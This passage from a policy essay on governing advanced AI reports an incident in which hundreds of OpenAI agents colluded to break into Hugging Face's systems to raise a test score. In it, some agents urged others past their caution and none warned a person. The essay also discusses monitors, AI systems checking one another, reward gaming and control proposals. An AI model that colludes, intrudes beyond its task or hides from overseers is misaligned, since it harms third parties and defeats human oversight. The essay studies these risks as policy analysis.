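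Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. OpenAI believes this began because it had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks.

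The agents occasionally restrained one another. Some refused to take part. When one proposed emailing an outsider to ask for access to data, another objected, and the first dropped the idea. More often, they made one another less cautious. One agent paused because it recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, but continued after another told it to go ahead.

Of the 533 agents active while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions for any attempt to warn a person. They found none, though in three to six cases an agent considered it.

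These agents were especially poorly suited to checking one another. About 95% were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They could communicate and had days to build on one another's work, so they met several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. They were also trying to get a better test score, not power over people. The incident is strong evidence that agents with different tasks can adopt a common project that nobody gave them, but only weak evidence that agents from rival companies would do the same. OpenAI also found that putting its models in ChatGPT's normal set-up could make them over 100 times less likely to break into systems during such tests.

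Hugging Face, an independent company, detected the attack through its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the unauthorised messages, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

However, Hugging Face caught the agents only after they had broken in. OpenAI had not been running its usual monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted it more than a day before the break-in. A developer that monitors its own agents can therefore catch them earlier than an outsider can.

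### Whether people could tell which AI is right

To check another system's work, an AI has to understand it. A less capable AI can sometimes do this, because verifying an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a simple program can check a mathematical proof that it could never have discovered. But a weak AI would find it much harder to judge a superintelligence's plan to reorganise a country's electricity supply.

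Rival AIs might also find a fault in another AI but be unable to stop it. If self-improvement gave one AI far more power than all its rivals combined, it could carry on after they had exposed it.

People would also have to settle disputes between AIs. Suppose one AI warns that a dam's software has a hidden flaw, and the AI that wrote the software replies that its accuser is a competitor trying to win the contract. If the first AI can reproduce the flaw on a test copy, the engineers do not have to trust either AI. But if two AIs disagree about whether a tax will cause a recession in ten years, nobody can run a quick test, and people may believe the one that argues better.

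The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult this can be even with current models. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on about $400,000 worth of analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing without question. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying, but could not rule it out. Without AI, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

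A model from another company might have given a more independent analysis, but OpenAI would have had to show a competitor's system how its unreleased models reason. OpenAI removed some details from the published investigation to protect its intellectual property. Companies that want to check a rival's AI will often need information the rival has a commercial reason to withhold.

### Whether mass adoption would prove alignment

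Zuckerberg expects users to do much of the checking. In his essay for Meta, he argues that people will not adopt agents that act against their interests, so once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He thinks this should be enough to create the balance of power he wants.

But people often use products they do not trust. Platformer describes Meta's social media apps as hugely profitable but more tolerated than admired. Many people stay on them because their friends do, and they might feel they had to use an AI agent if employers and shops expected everyone to have one.

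Even if people trusted their agents, that would show only that the agents seemed to serve them well. A user can see whether an agent booked the right train, but probably not whether it chose a worse insurer because the insurer paid Meta a commission. People may also trust an agent because it is pleasant or because it flatters them, as one version of GPT-4o did.

Mass use is very good at revealing rare faults. If a fault appears once in ten million conversations, a developer that tests a million will probably miss it, but a billion users who each have one conversation a day will encounter it about 100 times daily. Mass use is much worse at revealing an AI that behaves well until it has something to gain by behaving badly. An agent that would betray its users only once it controlled enough of the economy would have a perfect record up to that point, and billions of people would depend on it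 by then.

An agent can also harm other people while serving its user faithfully. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Suppose every fishing boat has a superintelligent agent that is very good at finding cod. Each agent does exactly what its skipper wants, and together they destroy the fishery. The skippers might all prefer a limit on catches, but none of them can impose one on the others. Zuckerberg accepts legal boundaries on what agents may do, which could include a catch limit, but then a government would be protecting the fishery instead of the agents keeping one another in check.

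### The case for several independent checkers

Most of these problems would be worse with a single superintelligence. All its copies would share the same faults, no other system could match it, and people who doubted its advice could not get a second opinion. In the dam example, five inspectors who share a blind spot still reduce the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to 5%.

Naam similarly argues that the whole AI community should "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". His interviewers add that a singleton would be an "uncorrectable monopoly", whereas one model's blind spot could not compromise a society that used many models. The Hugging Face incident supports this point, because the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer if OpenAI had also run Hugging Face's security.

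More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each of five AIs independently objects to 5% of safe plans, at least one will object to about 23% of safe plans. Letting any one AI block a plan would stop a lot of useful work, but requiring a majority would mean ignoring the one AI that noticed what the others had missed. It would be better to let a single objection trigger an investigation by people and other AIs.

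This is a good argument for having several strong developers, with auditors who do not depend on any of them. It is a much weaker argument for giving everyone a superintelligence, because a billion people using the same model would add few independent checks.

### Competition that leaves people out

Even if rival AIs restrained one another, people could lose their say in what happens. Dean Ball believes many people think this is inevitable but rarely admit it, which he calls the "silent consensus". He describes a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts, allocate money and make products better than any person could, even with AI help. Human managers would only slow the company down, so it would have a strong incentive to stop involving them.

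Suppose a freight company has a manager approve every contract by the next morning, while its competitor lets an AI sign within seconds. Customers move to the competitor, and the first company has to let its AI sign too or go out of business. If this happens throughout the economy, people will no longer make most of the important decisions, even if no AI rebels and no owner wants this outcome. Aligned agents would not prevent it, because each company's AI would be doing what the company had asked.

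One objection is that nobody controls the world economy now. Ball agrees that nobody directs it from the top, but points out that humans collectively still have more influence over the world than anything else does. He also argues that people should not have to give way to wiser machines, just as a citizen does not lose their rights because a neighbour has better judgement. This is a good reason for people to stay in charge, but it does not explain how they could. Ball acknowledges that it is hard to describe a future in which they do.

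Governments could require a person to approve certain decisions, as many countries require a doctor to sign a prescription. If the rule applied to every company in a country, none would lose business to a domestic rival by obeying it. They might still lose business to foreign companies. The approval could also become a formality, because a manager who has to approve a thousand contracts a day doesn't have time to judge each one.

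Zvi Mowshowitz thinks every current plan for building superintelligence would either hand control to AIs, lead to something at least as bad, or be too unstable to last. The only alternative he knows of is not to build it. He may be too pessimistic, since someone could still find a better plan, but those who want to build superintelligence should be able to say how people would stay in control.

Amodei rejects handing government over to AI. He wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, and he distinguishes letting an AI design a cancer drug from letting it run a country. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has said this consistently, but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice. Amodei's distinction would also be hard to apply to the two freight companies, because each delegates only an ordinary business task.

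The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes, more specifically, that people use AI to monitor and control other AIs, and keep the aligned systems more capable than the misaligned ones. This would deliberately give one side an advantage, unlike Zuckerberg's balance among competing agents. Barak does not think the current path will achieve it. According to Mowshowitz, the proposal would need a cap on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Competing companies and countries would have to agree to the cap, or someone would have to be strong enough to impose it on them.

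## Arrangements between open access and central control

Barak's cap would apply to everyone, but most concrete proposals are narrower. They restrict one capability, one group of users, or access during the first few months after a model is ready, and leave everything else open. A good arrangement would prevent the worst misuse without letting whoever runs it dominate everyone else. It would also be the least restrictive measure that works, as the proportionality test requires.

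### Releasing models to defenders first

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to people who can repair the flaws it finds, and opens it to the public later. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to dozens of other organisations that maintain widely used software. According to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

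Nolan reported in July that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6, the family of models that includes Sol, in restricted tiers after US officials intervened.

Defenders' head start can be longer than the delay. Suppose a developer holds a model back from the public for four months, and open-weight models match its hacking skills six months after its release. Defenders then have four months before attackers can try to trick the public version into helping them, and ten months before anyone can run a model that is equally good at hacking and has no safeguards. Holding a model back may also slow open-weight developers, because they cannot train on its outputs until its release.

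But a head start helps only those who use it. Many of the attackers in the autumn of 2026 relied on leaked passwords and badly configured systems, which Microsoft cannot fix for its customers. The advantage is also brief. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's network test, but its successors passed it within months, so developers would have to stage the release of each major model. Staged release also works poorly against biological threats, since four months is too short to protect a country's buildings against a new virus.

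Whoever draws up the list of defenders has power over those left off it. After the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, the British government began to study how losing the best American models would affect Britain's economy and cyber defences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A British hospital could lose a defensive tool this way without having done anything wrong. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this power, though a foreign hospital might still have no standing to appeal.

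Tiered access is less restrictive than withholding a whole model. The public can still use most of the model, for tasks such as tax returns and chemistry homework, while only approved users get its full hacking skills. Tiers work only if the safeguards on the public tier are hard to bypass, so it makes sense to withhold the whole model until testers have tried to bypass them.

### Mandatory tests and the charge of licensing

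Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, whether the weights are open or closed. In the Anthropic post of July 2026, he supported exempting less capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities. He argued that test results rather than assumptions should settle whether open models are more dangerous.

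The same test can be much harder for an open-weight model to pass. Testers should examine each model as an attacker would find it, which for a closed model means with its filters on. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so testers would have to strip them too. If a closed and an open model both contained the knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus, the closed one might pass and the open one fail. Mandatory testing could therefore keep the strongest open models off the market without any law against open weights. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as a possible way around this.

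In August, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, called such plans "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Kahn, Sacks believes models would wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such constraint. Sacks also repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the largest companies and spare smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue.

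Kahn thinks Sacks presents a false choice. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people support licensing drivers. China also has some AI rules that are stricter than America's, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. These examples answer the claim that regulation destroys competition, but not the worry about queues. Two teams that each need three weeks per model can test about 35 models a year, so a low threshold would soon produce a backlog.

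Mandatory testing amounts to licensing if a product cannot be released after the test until a regulator approves it. American drug law requires such approval for sales but not for trials. A company may begin a human trial 30 days after it notifies the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects, but it may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it. A slow regulator can therefore delay a trial by no more than 30 days, but it can keep a drug off the market indefinitely.

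Amodei's July post did not say who could stop a model that failed testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation that would make testing more like licensing. The government could block models that testers found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that officials could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally, but only under clear procedures and where the risk to society was unacceptable. Sacks' description fits this version better than the one he was criticising.

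A regulator with the power to block releases could stop a developer from publishing a model that would help a novice make a virus. Once such a model is published, neither a company's promise nor a fine can undo the release. The regulator could not block models developed elsewhere, so Amodei says testing would need to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree because it does not want AI-designed pathogens either. Officials could also use the power to hold up a model because its developer had criticised the president. Short deadlines, published tests and courts that can overrule the regulator would make this harder. An equally reliable but milder measure would be hard to find for models that might help with mass killing, but the threat of a lawsuit is enough for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice.

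### Giving the government unfinished models

In an essay published by Meta, Zuckerberg proposes sharing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, with the government. This would give the government time to make repairs, but not a veto. He prefers this to a fixed review timetable because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead. He accepts that taking longer might be safer if an American company had a lead of more than a few months.

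Part of this already happens. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to evaluate before release. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the order also told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where industry and government could find and fix software flaws.

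An unfinished model may not reveal what the finished one can do. Much of a model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model practises tasks and developers reward success. A government that received a checkpoint from before that stage might use it to find and repair some flaws but miss others that the final model would find a few weeks later. The plan therefore needs several checkpoints, including late ones, which leave less time for repairs.

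With early access, officials could learn of a biological danger but do little about it. If they found that a checkpoint could guide a novice through making a virus, and the company still wanted to release it on schedule, they could only try to persuade the company not to.

The plan takes nothing from the public, but it regularly gives the state the newest models first. Officials could use a model that finds flaws in a power station's software to break into a journalist's phone. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules of his voluntary scheme and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Courts and legislators cannot enforce limits they have never seen, though publication alone would not prevent abuse. Congress could also allow early access only for defensive work and have an inspector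 check the records of what officials asked the models to do.

### Deterring states and denying individuals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend a balance of power for states and nonproliferation for terrorists. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang joined Meta a few months later to lead its AI work. Their argument about states goes like this:

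1. A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could threaten the survival of its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody.
2. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project whether or not they expect it to succeed.
3. They can stop it fairly easily, by secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres.
4. Each state knows this, so none makes an open attempt at dominance.

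"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another from seeking sole control of AI, because each could sabotage a rival's attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states announce which actions would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

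Katzke and Futerman also cite the threat of sabotage as a reason not to race. They differ from Hendrycks and colleagues mainly on whether that threat would keep the peace. Everyone would recognise the event that triggers nuclear retaliation, but a training run that might lead to superintelligence looks much like any other. METR needed about 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's progress, even with the company's help. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds and watching rivals' projects among the "wicked problems", which have no clear criteria for success.

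Sabotage may also fail, or succeed and start a war. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. If one state sabotaged another's AI project each year, and each attack had a 3% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war in ten years would be about 26%.

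Hendrycks and colleagues would limit individuals' access to dangerous AI in three ways. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, perhaps using chips that report their location. Developers would protect the weights of their strongest models from theft. Companies would screen requests for dangerous help, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. These measures could, for some time, keep a terrorist from getting a frontier model, but they cannot recall Kimi K3 or any other model whose weights are already public.

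Most people would hardly notice chip tracking, since few households buy the chips used in data centres. The rest of the strategy balances the strongest states against one another and leaves other countries to rely on those states' restraint. The United States and China can sabotage each other's projects, so each has some protection from the other. Indonesia probably cannot sabotage either country's projects, and would depend on one of them for chips.

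### Tracing actions to a responsible person

Dean Ball would rather hold people responsible for what they do with AI than decide in advance who may use it. He wants individuals to keep their autonomy even at some loss of security and growth, and thinks this autonomy depends on their being responsible for misuse. He therefore wants high-stakes actions to be traceable, and accepts collective action only against a narrow class of serious risks. He thinks people should be free to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

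Ball does not say how tracing would work, but it could work like car number plates, which anyone can read but only the registry can link to a name. An agent would need a similar credential to transfer a large sum or order synthetic DNA, but not to explain a poem. A court could order the registry to reveal the agent's owner.

Criminals could run an open-weight model without a credential, but banks and DNA suppliers could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Such refusals would not stop agents from breaking in through a software flaw, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Better records might, however, have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner.

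Tracing, like any threat of punishment, does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. Ball's narrow class of serious risks would have to cover such attacks, but he does not specify in his principles which capabilities belong in that class, so the harder question of when to restrict access remains open.

The registry would also give the government power. A government that could identify every agent's owner could learn who had organised a strike, so Ball wants privacy to be central to any such system. One solution would be to split the information between two bodies in different branches of government, so that neither could identify an owner alone. With that protection, tracing is among the mildest measures, because it leaves people free to act and holds them responsible afterwards.

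### Making society harder to attack

Restrictions on AI matter less if defences are good enough to make attacks fail. Buterin's version of this idea is d/acc, introduced in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for "defensive", though also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over others, and to make them available to all. His examples include air filters, early detection of outbreaks, provably secure software, and tools that help readers recognise false claims.

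An air filter is almost purely defensive because it can't be used to attack anyone. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Someone would have to decide which technologies count as defensive, and for the most useful AI models the answer may depend on who has them. For biology, the case for d/acc is strongest in the long run, once air filters are in place, and weakest in the years before then.

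In a January 2025 essay, Buterin also described a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if defence needs more time. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly approval from three international bodies, while consumer hardware would be exempt. The approval would apply to every such chip or none, so the three bodies could not switch off only an enemy's data centres. This is a clever answer to the danger of selective control, though a government that had stockpiled older chips could gain a great deal from a pause.

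Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to AI policy. They announced a research organisation for this purpose, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond aligning models and limiting access to them. They treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected part.

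Kapoor and colleagues emphasise institutions, whereas Buterin emphasises technologies. Their example is medicine, where AI might discover new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations, rather than conclude, as some people do, that AI will change little. Faster trials would also help in an epidemic.

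Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they do not start with control in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble electricity or the internet, whose main problems included inequality. Better backups and faster drug trials are worth having whichever view is right.

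However, their own argument that people and organisations adapt more slowly than AI improves also applies to defenders, many of whom are slow even to install updates. Resilience is the mildest approach and gives hardly anyone power over others, but it may arrive too late for the first attack unless something else gives defenders more time.

### Laws and agreements in December 2026

Governments have so far relied mainly on disclosure and company controls. None of the following rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

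| Rule or agreement | Status | Main duties of large developers | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No approval needed |
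| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No approval needed |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None, because it is voluntary |

The EU's rules come closest to central control. The Commission can itself evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to act after release is more useful with closed models than with open ones. It can order a company to stop offering open weights, but it cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

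The American state laws inform officials and the public but leave release decisions to companies. They may also miss some powerful models. California and New York define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is risky enough for its strictest rules. As training becomes more efficient, laws based on computing power will cover fewer powerful models unless legislators lower the thresholds.

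The White House has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. He would also keep companies liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the safety rules, Mynavi News reports.

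Zuckerberg, Amodei and the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the January date.

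The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose who checks its work, which has proved risky in accounting. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from advising it than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Auditors of AI models would be more useful if a similar body could inspect their work and companies could not dismiss them for unwelcome reports.

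### Limits on capability and speed

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limiting what companies build rather than who may use it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that superintelligence should not become too capable relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

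A common limit could help preserve a balance of power, because rivals would have time to catch up once the leader had to stop. It could also destroy the balance if one company secretly went further while the others stopped. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits largely on how well models predict text, but outsiders cannot check its published scores because they come from its private code.

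Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that this one has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve the model without changing the score. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

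| Model | Prediction score before reinforcement learning (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure or rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing its job. He prefers a combination of approaches, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

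Amodei and Kaplan also want companies to wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give researchers time to study the model first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the original schedule or the delay, and that Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could check both if they were free to publish their findings.

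Limits on capability would prevent the worst misuse only if companies stopped before a model became dangerous, and for hacking they have already passed that point. Some critics therefore want a permanent prohibition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams. A ban would restrict everyone equally, but someone would have to inspect every large data centre, and other countries would have to agree.

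### What the opponents agree on and what divides them

Zuckerberg and Amodei agree on more than their public argument suggests. Both oppose banning Chinese open models, support export controls on advanced chips, and signed an accord that calls for outside auditors. Neither wants one company in charge. Amodei told his critics in August that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this because they need computers too. Altman, who wants limits on superintelligence, also warns against concentrating power in one person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

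Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about who should have the final say over a model's release. Zuckerberg would leave the decision to companies, under criteria that their independent directors approve, while the government gets early access and advises. Amodei wants a public authority that can block a release. Directors may be reluctant to give up revenue, and a public authority may be reluctant to give up control, so the choice depends partly on which failure seems easier to correct. Nobody can recall open weights, which is a good reason to give outsiders more say over releasing them.

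They also disagree about what evidence is needed before restricting a model. Zuckerberg would change his approach to biological risk "if we begin to see harmful examples", whereas Amodei would restrict a model that failed a test even if it had not yet hurt anyone. They could reduce this disagreement by agreeing beforehand which test results would count as a harmful example. If novices with a certain model completed a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory procedure five times as often as novices without it, Zuckerberg could treat that as evidence of harm to come, and Amodei could accept that a model without such an effect should be released on schedule.

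A waiting period for self-improvement, during which a company couldn't use a new model to build a stronger one, might be easier to agree on than a delay in public release. Zuckerberg's greatest fear is a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself. Under this rule, customers could use the model during the wait if it had passed its safety tests. But Zuckerberg also believes that any company that holds back on self-improvement will fall behind, so he would probably accept the rule only if his rivals, including those in China, had to follow it too.
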